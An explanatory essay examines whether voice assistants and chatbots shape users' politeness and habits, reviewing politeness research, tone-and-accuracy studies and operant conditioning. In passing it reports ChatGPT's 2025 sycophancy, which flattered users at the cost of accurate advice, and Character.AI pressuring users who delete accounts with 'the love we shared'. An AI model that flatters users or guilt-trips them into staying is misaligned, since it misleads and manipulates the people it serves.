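# How AI assistants change the way their users speak and behave

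## What it means for an assistant to shape a user's habits

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT take requests in ordinary language. Users may get into the habit of wording their requests in whatever way gets a good response. Some parents and researchers suspect that this habit also changes how people talk to each other.

Suppose someone needs the Spanish for "the boiler is broken". They might ask a Spanish-speaking colleague, "Sorry, could you tell me how to say 'the boiler is broken'?" They might ask a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with a built-in voice assistant, "Alexa, how do you say 'the boiler is broken' in Spanish?" The request starts with "Alexa" because the speaker needs a wake word to start listening. They might type "boiler is broken, in Spanish" to a chatbot. Both requests to machines leave out the apology and the "could you", and the typed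 one has no verb of asking.

None of this shows that a machine has shaped anyone. People already use separate registers, or ways of speaking reserved for one kind of listener, with toddlers, bosses and dogs, and they may have another for machines.

### Why people soften requests

The most influential account of the missing "sorry" and "could you" comes from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which draws on three unrelated languages, Tamil, English and Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico). Its central idea is face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* (Dimitrova-Galaczi) summarises face as two wants, positive face, which is the want to be approved of, and negative face, which is the want to act without interference. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses them to do something they had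 not chosen to do.

Brown and Levinson gave the size of the threat a formula:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the culture considers the act to be. The larger W is, the more the speaker should soften the act.

Speakers soften requests with politeness markers ("please", "thanks", a greeting) and by making them indirectly, in a form that does not match their purpose. "Could you open the window?" is literally a question about ability. Some indirect requests require the listener to infer a lot. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* gives the example "Isn't it cold in here?", which a literal-minded listener may answer with "Yes, it is" without turning on the heater.

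"Please" is a less reliable softener than parents tend to assume. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, had five people rate each of more than 10,000 online requests as if a co-worker had emailed them. They put the ratings on a scale where the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7. These are some of their results for requests between Wikipedia editors:

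| Form of request | Average score | Share among the politest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Please" mid-sentence ("Could you please say more") | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| "Can you" or "will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start ("Please do not remove warnings") | −0.30 | 22% |

The proposed explanation is that an opening "please" usually introduces a command, and the bluntness of the command makes the "please" seem insincere. "Could you" lets the hearer say no. But the example in the table is a reprimand, so the low score may come partly from Wikipedia editors using such sentences to reprimand people.

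A later experiment gives some reason to think so. Trotzke, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Asking for help*, described a man at a train station with two heavy suitcases and asked 330 English and German speakers whether he was talking to his brother, a coworker or a stranger. Participants tended to think he was talking to someone close when he said "Help me with this!" and to someone more distant when he said "Please help me with this!" Their answers for the "please" version did not differ significantly from those for questions such as "Can you help me with this?" Guessing who is being addressed is a different task from rating politeness, so the two findings can both be right. An opening "please" probably sounds fine in a plea for help but cold in a telling-off.

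"Please" is also rarer than people think. Chalfoun, Rossi and Stivers (2024), in *The magic word?*, found it in only 7 percent of everyday requests between people. They used it mainly when the request fitted badly with what was going on. A child who never says "please" to a smart speaker is therefore asking for things not so differently from how adults ask each other.

A machine has no power over its owner, and a request for a translation hardly imposes on it. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, add that a chatbot has no face to threaten, so a request can succeed without politeness. The formula therefore predicts that people will be blunter with machines than with other people from the first day, before any machine has had a chance to influence them. The remaining courtesy is harder to explain than the bluntness. About one in ten of the ChatGPT requests that Šekrst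 and Karlić sampled from 2025 still carried some marker of politeness.

### How the worry arose

Parents with smart speakers at home began to worry about their children's manners. Walk's four-year-old daughter loved the family's Amazon Echo, but in *Amazon Echo is magical. It's also turning my kid into an asshole*, Walk (2016) complained that "Alexa tolerates poor manners". The device required no "please" or "thank you", and Walk doubted that a small child could see why it was all right to boss Alexa around but not a person. Walk asked Amazon for a children's mode that would respond only to "Alexa, please".

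Other parents had noticed the same thing. In Quartz's *Parents are worried the Amazon Echo is conditioning their kids*, a father of five said his children pushed the assistant further than they would push a human. By 2018, the worry had extended to how children would treat people outside the home. Childwise, a firm that researches children's media use, asked in The Independent's *Amazon's Alexa to reward children who behave politely*, "Will they then start doing the same to shop assistants or teachers?" Amazon and Google introduced politeness features for children that year. Many psychologists were less worried, and the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reported that some suspected the issue was a distraction.

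With chatbots, the worry extended to adults and to habits other than manners. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers found words chatbots overuse, such as "delve", turning up more often in recorded talk. The article calls the whole process operant conditioning, which means learning from the consequences of one's actions. Courtesy remained part of the debate. Šekrst and Karlić recount that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said users' pleases and thank-yous cost the company tens of millions a year and called it "money well spent".

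### What has to be true

The strong claim is that assistants change, in a lasting way, how their users treat other people. For that to happen by the route Walk feared, four things have to hold in sequence:

1. The assistant responds differently to different conduct.
2. The user adjusts to the difference.
3. The adjustment becomes a habit.
4. The habit reaches the user's dealings with other people.

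An assistant may work better with certain phrasing without changing how its users speak. A chatbot might give slightly better answers to one phrasing than to another, but its users might never adjust because they see one answer at a time and have nothing to compare it with. Users can also adjust without forming a lasting habit. Someone might quickly learn the commands one smart speaker needs, then drop them within a day of buying a different one. Even a lasting habit may not affect how users treat other people. Someone might speak curtly to a smart speaker out of habit for ten years and still be polite to waiters.

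The first step is doubtful in Walk's own example because Alexa, as the post describes it, responds the same way to both requests, playing the song with or without "please". The child is simply not penalised for leaving the word out. That could still matter, since saying "please" takes a little effort and earns nothing, but it is a weaker push towards rudeness than a device that favours it.

A better case comes from a Pittsburgh family in the South China Morning Post's *'Please Alexa', 'Thank you Siri'*. Jeremy Bloom politely asked Alexa several times to turn the music down at dinner, but nothing happened. Bloom then shouted "Alexa, zip it", and the music stopped. The family laughed, and telling Alexa to zip it is now common in the house. The device responded differently to the shout, perhaps only because a short shout is easier to pick out over music, and the family adjusted. It is harder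 to say whether they formed a habit, and nothing in the article suggests that they speak this way to people.

An assistant's influence on habits is more complicated when the chatbot remembers its users, because the chatbot changes too. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user at the five hundredth exchange is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the tenth, partly because of the user's own earlier behaviour. They also list forming routines separately from transferring AI use between settings such as home and work, which is roughly the distinction between a habit and its spread.

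### Momentary adjustment, habit and carryover

A *momentary adjustment* is a change in how someone addresses an assistant that lasts only as long as the assistant's responses make it worthwhile. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of an assistant that respond differently to the same wording, then checking whether the two groups' wording becomes different while they use it.

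A *habit* is a behaviour that a familiar setting triggers and that persists even when it is no longer rewarded. So we can test for a habit by making the behaviour unrewarding and seeing whether it continues. Psychologists developed this test by training animals to press a lever for food, then spoiling the food, for instance by poisoning it. Animals that were working for the food stop pressing, while those with a habit continue.

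The result has been hard to get in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment in which volunteers learned to press keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. De Wit and colleagues (2018) report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that they tried to produce habits by repetition in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

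Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of the people who seemed to act out of habit in the snack studies still wanted the snack. They used money instead of food. After 107 students had trained for one or three days, a key press that had earned money began to lose it. The amount of training again made no difference, and far fewer people kept pressing. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the rule change.

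So a test of habit in assistant users has to make sure that the old wording no longer has any advantage and that the user knows this. With a smart speaker, the short command would have to fail. An update that let the speaker handle long polite sentences would not be enough, because the short command would still work and still be shorter.

Even then, people may keep doing something because it serves another purpose. In one study, people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while others stopped. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that the regulars may have wanted the full cinema experience, and that stale popcorn was good enough for that. Similarly, the Blooms may keep saying "zip it" because they find it funny.

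These results don't mean that people have no habits. Three days of pressing keys is far less practice than years of using a smart speaker at home, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that habits do appear in the laboratory when people must respond fast. A command shouted across a room is probably closer to those conditions than a prompt (the text a user types to a chatbot) that someone stops to think about. Still, the laboratory record means that seeing people do something often is not enough to show that it has become a habit.

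*Carryover*, which some researchers call spillover, is the effect of interacting with a machine on later interactions with people. Researchers can test for it by randomly assigning people to different kinds of interaction with an assistant and then comparing how they treat another person. Random assignment matters because if people who are curt with Alexa are also curt with their colleagues, the most likely explanation is that they were already curt.

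Carryover does not require a habit. An irritating half hour with a voice assistant could make someone curt in their next conversation and have no effect by morning. A habit may also stay in the setting where someone learned it. *The Addict in Us all* uses a definition from Neal and colleagues, in which a habit is triggered by cues that were present when the person performed the behavior in the past. For a smart speaker, those cues would be the wake word and perhaps the kitchen, and a classroom has neither. The more a child's curtness is a habit in this sense, the less clear it is why a teacher would encounter it.

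People use the words "shape" and "habit" loosely. *Role Reversals* describes an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Participants who believed they were helping to train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, and kept doing so after the AI was gone. One of the researchers called the shift "habitual". It did outlast its purpose, which was to teach the system fairness. But the players may have kept rejecting bad offers because they had come to care more about fairness, rather than out of habit. Their behavior also first changed because they believed they were training an AI, not because an assistant rewarded them.

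### Changes in people and changes in averages

All these tests concern individuals, while much of the evidence about chatbots comes from averages over large collections of prompts. An average can change because different people have joined or left the group, even if no individual behaves differently. This is called a composition effect. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 20 percent of them say "please". Two years later they all behave as before, but 3,000 newcomers have joined, of whom 8 percent say "please". The overall share has fallen from 20 percent to 11 percent.

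Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that politeness markers had become less common. The number of ChatGPT users grew enormously in between, and they say their design cannot distinguish a change in existing users' habits from the arrival of new users with different habits. Comparing averages can also miss real changes. If half of a chatbot's users grow terser while the other half learn to write long, careful instructions, the average prompt may look much the same as before.

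Following the same people over time helps distinguish changes in their behavior from differences that already existed between them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied politeness by comparing different people and by following the same people over time. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users with high reputations were less polite than users with low ones, which could mean that status makes people blunt or that blunt people gain status. On Wikipedia, they compared editors before and after an election to higher status. The politer editors were more likely to win, and after winning they became less polite. This is much better evidence that the people themselves changed, though editors with new powers also have different things to ask for, which may affect how politely they write.

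## Which ways of asking assistants reward

An assistant can reward a way of asking with a better answer, a longer or friendlier one, or the same answer for less effort. These rewards can conflict. An assistant that gives better answers to careful requests may still get its users into the habit of making brief ones, because those take less effort.

### Voice assistants and "please"

The clearest early case comes from James Gaskin, who teaches information systems at Brigham Young University and watched his daughter talk to Alexa on a smart speaker he had bought. According to International Business Times, Alexa could keep a conversation with her going for hours but had trouble understanding her when she said "please". Gaskin found that the device worked less well when people said "please" or "thank you", so his daughter was more likely to get an answer if she left out "please".

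The story includes no failure rate, and it doesn't quite match Walk's account, in which "please" made no difference to Alexa. Both could be right, since an extra word may have caused some commands to fail but not others.

Amazon and Google introduced features that reward children for asking politely by thanking or complimenting them, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). A compliment is probably a weaker incentive than a failed command, because a child who leaves out "please" still gets what they asked for.

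### Better answers

A single word rarely makes a chatbot fail, so researchers have looked for subtler effects, usually by putting polite or rude phrases in front of multiple-choice exam questions and counting the right answers. An early test, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Impolite prompts often produced worse answers, and heavy flattery did not reliably help.

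The next well-known result was the opposite. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones. It got 80.8 percent right when they asked very politely and 84.8 percent when they were very rude, a difference of only two questions. When the pair reran the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

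The longer paper also put 570 questions from 57 subjects to four models, and added flattery and death threats to the list of tones. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, later used the same questions with reworded openings, and told the models to reason step by step. Here are each model's worst and best tones in the two tests, with the percentage of right answers:

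| Model | May 2026 | July 2026, reasoning step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 (threatening) to 81.3 (neutral) | 87.8 (neutral) to 89.0 (rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 (neutral) to 90.7 (threatening) | 87.7 (rude) to 90.1 (neutral) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2 (threatening) to 82.4 (neutral) | 86.2 (polite) to 87.0 (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 (flattering) to 73.0 (polite) | 85.3 (rude) to 88.3 (neutral) |

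Neutral wording was GPT-4o's best tone in May and its worst in July, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it was the worst in May and the best in July. The two lightweight models had swings of 11 and 12 points in May, but of 3 points or less in July. Step-by-step reasoning may make small models less sensitive to tone, although the new openings could also explain the change. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much reasoning a model does, but they call this speculation. Whatever the cause, users of these models could not have learned a rule about tone that held for long.

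Other tests also find small effects of tone. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) put 1,446 questions to three models. Rude prompts lowered scores by at most about 3 points in any subject. Only four of the 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times each. They compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" with prompts that began "I order you to answer the following question". Overall, the two openings did about equally well. On individual questions, GPT-4o's share of right answers could differ by 60 points between them, but the team found no way to predict which opening would do better. An instruction about how to format the answer mattered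 more overall. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points.

The same team tested threats and bribes in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). One threat, listed by Search Engine Journal, was "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" The team found that threats and bribes had no meaningful effect on benchmark scores.

All these tests mark answers right or wrong, which leaves out much of what people use chatbots for. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored open-ended replies instead. They built PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from friendly requests to put-downs such as "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." Scripts, rather than live users, sent each prompt to five models (Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat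 and Llama 3) after a polite conversation, after a rude one, and with no conversation before it. This produced 22,500 replies. Each reply's score, from 0 to 1, was the average of eight automatic measures such as coherence, readability and toxicity.

The study's abstract says that polite prompts improve replies by up to 11 percent, but politeness made no statistically significant difference in English or Hindi. The difference was significant in Spanish, where blunt, taunting prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones.

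The English result that held up was that replies scored 0.03 higher when the earlier conversation was polite than when it was rude. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since one of the eight measures is how closely a reply resembles the user's earlier questions, and a calm reply probably resembles polite questions more than insults. The eight measures do not include whether the reply is true.

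Tone made a clearer difference in an experiment with real people. In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), American supervisors used GPT-4o to draft a toy company's public statement about a toy that had made children ill. They then asked twice for improvements while expressing praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Raters who did not know the participant's tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.84 after neutral requests, 3.70 after praise and 3.53 after anger. The average after blame, 3.32, was not significantly different from neutral.

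This is the best evidence that tone can improve the kind of reply people use at work, but it comes from one writing task and one model. The researchers also dropped 64 of 200 participants for not following instructions. People told to sound proud or angry may also have said more about what they wanted changed. The researchers adjusted for prompt length, but length doesn't show how specific a prompt was.

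### Longer and warmer replies

Tone seems to affect the length of a reply more than its accuracy. In the July test by Kumar and Dobariya, the tone with the shortest replies cut length by 13 to 44 percent compared with the tone with the longest, depending on the model. But the rude opening includes a request for brevity ("Do not waste my time or give any extra text"), and the neutral one includes a request for a single letter. The threatening opening includes a demand for an instant answer but no ban on extra text, so it is a fairer comparison with politeness. Replies to it were 0 to 27 percent shorter than replies to the polite opening.

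Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, looked at whole conversations. They started with chats from an earlier study, in which 30 people cooked from a recipe with help from an online assistant that was secretly a person. They grouped the cooks by four styles of asking and added an impolite style of their own.

They then had one language model imitate each style while another acted as the assistant, for 18,000 conversations. The assistants were three small models, DeepSeek-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. So four of the styles came from real people, but all the users in the experiment itself were simulated. These are the results for Llama, and the other two models ranked the styles in the same order by length:

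| Simulated user's style | Words of reply per recipe step | Pieces of information per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terse ("Next") | 43 | 1.87 |
| Polite and engaged | 53 | 2.03 |
| Impolite | 63 | 2.11 |
| Very polite | 68 | 2.11 |
| Inquisitive | 70 | 2.26 |

Across the three models, inquisitive users got 63 to 89 percent more words than terse ones, but only 21 to 38 percent more information. Much of this is probably because inquisitive users mostly ask questions, and more questions bring more answers, so it has little to do with courtesy. Impolite users also got longer replies than the polite and engaged ones in all three models, although the paper's summary of its results mistakenly reverses this.

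There is less evidence on warmth. Mehta and colleagues describe a study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested what models write when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Over 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with the largest of Google's Gemma models tested contained strongly negative emotional language, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. One reply included an apology for "absolutely abysmal performance". A user would almost certainly notice such language, but it was not a response to rudeness, since at least some of the rejections were neutral in tone.

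Some users want less warmth, and have changed how they write to get it. In 2025, many ChatGPT users complained that it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of that year. They found that some users had adopted a colder, more technical tone to discourage pleasantries. One user had changed "You are" to "Be" in ChatGPT's standing instructions, and said ChatGPT then sounded like Alexa.

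Others tried not to reveal the answer they were hoping for. One user advised against telling ChatGPT about feeling unwell after eating a banana and then asking whether bananas are an allergen, because it would lean towards that explanation. The user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. That may well get a more balanced reply, but it leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would want to know.

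These users deliberately adjusted their tone to an assistant's behaviour. It is hard to know how common this is, because Noshin and colleagues give no figure for tone alone. By a rough keyword count, about 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions against flattery. The evidence that a cold tone works comes only from users' own reports. Another user had learned to skip the compliments while reading, which requires no change of tone. About as much of the discussion was positive about the flattery as negative, and people who enjoy a warm reply have no reason to write coldly.

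### Less effort

Dropping courtesy saves users some typing or speaking, whichever model they use. Of the 30 people in the cooking study, 16 fell into the terse group, which often moved through a recipe with messages like "next". A more courteous cook wrote "Thanks, next step please", but either message is enough to get the next step.

Courtesy also uses computing power, because a model has to process a "thank you" like any other message and generate a reply. Most users never see the cost. Sam Altman said that polite words cost OpenAI tens of millions of dollars a year, and he called the money well spent. Bernays and colleagues cite him as having suggested that users leave these words out, which is hard to square with that remark.

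Businesses that build products on a model typically pay by the token (a word or piece of a word), so a tone that shortens replies lowers their bill. But rudeness is not a reliable way to economise. In the cooking simulations, polite and engaged users got 26 to 49 percent more information per unit of energy than impolite ones.

### Which differences a user could notice

Chatbots give usable replies to almost any wording, including typos, fragments and insults, so users get little feedback about which wording works better. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.3 percent to 79.3 percent under threat. The drop is statistically significant, but a user would need to ask about 6,000 questions in each tone to have a good chance of detecting it. Detecting even GPT-5-nano's 11-point drop would take over 200 questions in each tone. The user would also need to know the right answers, and people often ask because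 they don't. Each participant in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues used only one tone, so none of them could have discovered that praise worked better.

Chance also makes it harder to tell which ways of asking work. Meincke and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. If someone gets a bad answer, tries again with "please" and gets a good one, the improvement may have come from trying again rather than from the word "please".

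Voice assistants built on language models now seem to be just as tolerant. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested eight models that take in speech directly, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They made four recordings of each of 353 tasks, combining calm or frustrated wording with a calm or frustrated synthetic voice. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was calm, the models labelled 40 to 75 percent of the recordings as frustrated. But frustrated wording changed their accuracy by less than 4 points in either direction and didn't change the style of their replies.

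When the voice was frustrated but the wording was calm, no model labelled more than 3.1 percent of the recordings as frustrated. Human listeners who heard excerpts judged the voice correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The tone of voice had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher when the voice was frustrated, a difference its users would be unlikely to notice.

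The frustration was mild and each task was a single request, so anger that builds up over a long conversation might still have an effect. But someone who sounds a bit irritated with one of these assistants will probably get the same help as someone who doesn't, whereas a colleague might go quiet or ask what was wrong.

Users are most likely to learn from differences that show up in a single exchange, such as a failed command, an unwanted compliment, or a long reply where a short one would do. Being brief also saves effort, and this is the only such difference that comes with nearly every request to every assistant. It encourages users to be terse, but only up to a point, because they have to ask again if a request is too short to be clear.

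## Operant conditioning as an explanation

Operant conditioning is a theory of how consequences change behaviour. These consequences can be as small as the effort saved by a brief request. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the theory from the 1930s onwards, mostly by watching rats press levers and pigeons peck at lit discs, and believed the same principles applied to people.

### Cue, action and consequence

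Skinner (1969) argued in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* that a full account of a learned action has to specify the occasion on which it occurs, the action itself and the consequence that reinforces it. He objected that earlier psychologists, who described behaviour as responses to stimuli, had left out the consequence. When someone asks a smart speaker for jazz, the occasion is the presence of the speaker in the kitchen, the action is saying "Alexa, play jazz", and the consequence is the music. The speaker's presence makes the command more likely because the command has worked there before, but it doesn't force the command in the way that a tap below the knee forces a kick.

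Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect on behavior. If someone starts thanking a child for saying "please" and the child says it no more often than before, the thanks are not a reinforcer. So a researcher who finds that a chatbot writes longer replies to polite users has not yet shown that the longer replies reinforce politeness.

A positive reinforcer strengthens behaviour by appearing and a negative one by going away. People often say "negative reinforcement" when they mean punishment, but in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner counts both kinds of reinforcer as rewards in the everyday sense. Punishment means presenting a negative reinforcer or taking away a positive one. Here are these terms and some related ones, with examples of what they could look like with an assistant:

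| Term | Meaning | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reinforcement | An action becomes more frequent because of something it brings | A child says "please" more often after a smart speaker starts thanking her for it |
| Negative reinforcement | An action becomes more frequent because of something it ends | A user writes more coldly after finding that this stops a chatbot's flattery |
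| Punishment | An action brings something unpleasant or ends something pleasant | A chatbot answers a curt question with a lecture on manners |
| Extinction | An action becomes rarer because its reward has stopped | A user gives up on a voice command that no longer works |
| Shaping | Rewards go to closer and closer approximations of an action | A speaker for children accepts any sentence containing "please" at first, and later only a full polite question |
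| Reinforcement schedule | The rule that decides which actions earn a reward | A user reruns a prompt until a good answer turns up, sometimes on the second try and sometimes on the tenth |
| Stimulus control | An action comes to depend on the cue that was present when it paid off | A user speaks in clipped commands after the wake word and in sentences otherwise |

Real exchanges can involve several of these at once. Extinction began when Jeremy Bloom's polite requests to turn the music down didn't work. "Alexa, zip it" ended the noise, which is negative reinforcement if it made the family more likely to repeat the phrase. The family also laughed, which may have been a positive reinforcer, and in that case some of the reward for being rude to Alexa came from people.

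Animals that are rewarded for a behaviour only some of the time generally keep it up much longer after the rewards stop than animals that are rewarded every time. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957), Skinner describes a pigeon that had to peck a disc 900 times for each helping of grain. When the food stopped, the bird pecked another 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. Skinner saw the same principle in gambling machines, which pay out after an unpredictable number of plays.

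Chatbots combine continuous and intermittent reinforcement, since they give usable replies almost every time and very good ones irregularly. A user who credits the very good replies to a favourite phrase may therefore find that phrase harder to give up than a voice command that had always worked before it stopped working.

### How courtesy can fade without punishment

Skinner distrusted explanations that relied on unseen quantities inside the learner, and preferred to count how often an action occurred. Many later models of reward learning do use such a quantity. They give each action a value, V, which is the learner's running estimate of how well it pays, and they update it after every try:

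V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the learner just received. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single result moves the estimate. A result better than expected raises V, and a worse one lowers it.

Suppose a courteous prompt and a terse one both get the answer every time, and the answer is worth 0.90 to the user. Subtracting 0.10 for the effort of typing the courteous prompt and 0.02 for the terse one leaves net rewards of 0.80 and 0.88. If α is 0.2 and both values start at zero, the first use of the courteous prompt raises its value to 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16, and the second raises it to 0.16 + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.288. After ten uses of each, the courteous prompt has a value of about 0.71 and the terse one about 0.79.

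The model also needs a rule for choosing between them. A common one, called softmax, favours the option with the higher value without always picking it:

chance of terse = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is the terse value minus the courteous value, and β is the user's sensitivity to it. When β is zero, the user picks at random, and when β is very high, the user nearly always picks the higher-valued option. With a β of 5, the user in the example now picks the terse prompt about 59 percent of the time.

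Nothing has punished courtesy here. Its value rose with every try, and the child came to favor bluntness only because bluntness was slightly more rewarding. So a device that responds the same way to polite and blunt requests could still, in principle, make a child blunter.

The numbers are invented for illustration, and the size of the effect depends entirely on them.

Even with unlimited practice, a user with a reward sensitivity of 5 picks the terse prompt only 60 percent of the time. A sensitivity of 27 would raise that to 90 percent. If the user gets pleasure from being polite worth more than 0.08 in reward, they will pick the polite prompt more often than the terse one.

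Starting values also affect how quickly a user learns. Years of asking other people for things might give the courteous form a value of 0.80 before someone first uses an assistant. If the terse form starts at zero, this user will try it only about once in 56 requests and may take a long time to discover that it is rewarded. A user who is blunt with machines from the first day discovers this immediately.

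The rule also predicts persistence incorrectly. An action rewarded half the time ends up with about half the value of one rewarded every time, so it should fade about three tries sooner once the rewards stop. Skinner's animals instead kept repeating an action for longer if it had been rewarded only some of the time. The model shows how courtesy could decline, but it does not reliably predict how long terseness would last.

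### Superstition and prompting rituals

A reward can follow an action without depending on it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described giving hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

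Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. A few coincidences were enough to establish the routine. One bird that had begun hopping from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to bowlers who twist an arm after the ball has left their hand.

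Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that animals repeat a behavior because it happened to coincide with food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food on a timer and recorded what they did in each second between feedings. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in circles or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, all four eventually settled on pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

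Early on, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so food followed that action more often than any other. If Skinner was right, that behavior should have grown stronger, but the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began to peck.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reused Skinner's 15-second feeding interval. In their first experiment, four pigeons bobbed, stepped and bumped along the hopper wall without pecking it. The birds behaved almost identically, although each should have developed its own routine if the food had reinforced whatever it happened to be doing. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the routines probably came from the way pigeons naturally look for food. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled as if foraging on the ground.

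Skinner did not back down, writing "I am quite sure of my original observation" in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* and adding that he had often repeated it in lectures. But the dispute is mainly about why the routines appear, which a lecture demonstration can't settle.

Some users have prompting rituals, such as offering a chatbot money or threatening to kick a puppy. These rituals can be reinforced by accident, because answers vary from one try to the next and a better answer will often follow a threat that did nothing to produce it.

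However, the form of these rituals fits Timberlake and Lucas's explanation better than Skinner's. If users learned them purely by coincidence, one might add a row of asterisks and another might mention the weather. The well-known rituals are flattery, bribes and threats, which people also try on each other. Users probably had these habits before they used a chatbot, much as the pigeons already had their foraging behavior, and lucky answers then reinforce them.

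This is only suggestive, because researchers chose which rituals to test and may have missed odder ones. A better test would be to give people a chatbot whose answers are good or bad at random and see whether each person settles on their own ritual.

### Rewards for coming back

A single reply can reinforce both the wording of a request and the act of opening the app. If a chatbot is equally warm to every message, its warmth gives users no reason to prefer one wording over another, but it may well lead them to use the app again.

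Research on compulsive use is about users repeatedly returning to chatbots. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study at the university of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. Some were absorbed in role play, some were emotionally attached to a chatbot, and some couldn't stop asking it questions. One wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

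The researchers attribute this partly to loneliness and partly to design, including chatbots' agreeableness and instant feedback. They also point to Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, which warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared". Cancelling the deletion removes that threat, which is negative reinforcement if the relief makes people more likely to stay.

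These posts come from people who already suspect they have a problem, so the posts can't show how common it is or what caused it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it by the end and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing dependence may have caused the longer sessions. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

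Average use barely changed over the four weeks, staying close to the required minimum at 5.3 minutes a day. This result is more telling for a theory of reinforcement, because sessions should probably have grown longer if ChatGPT's replies strongly reinforced using it. However, an assigned daily task is not the best place to look for compulsion, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day.

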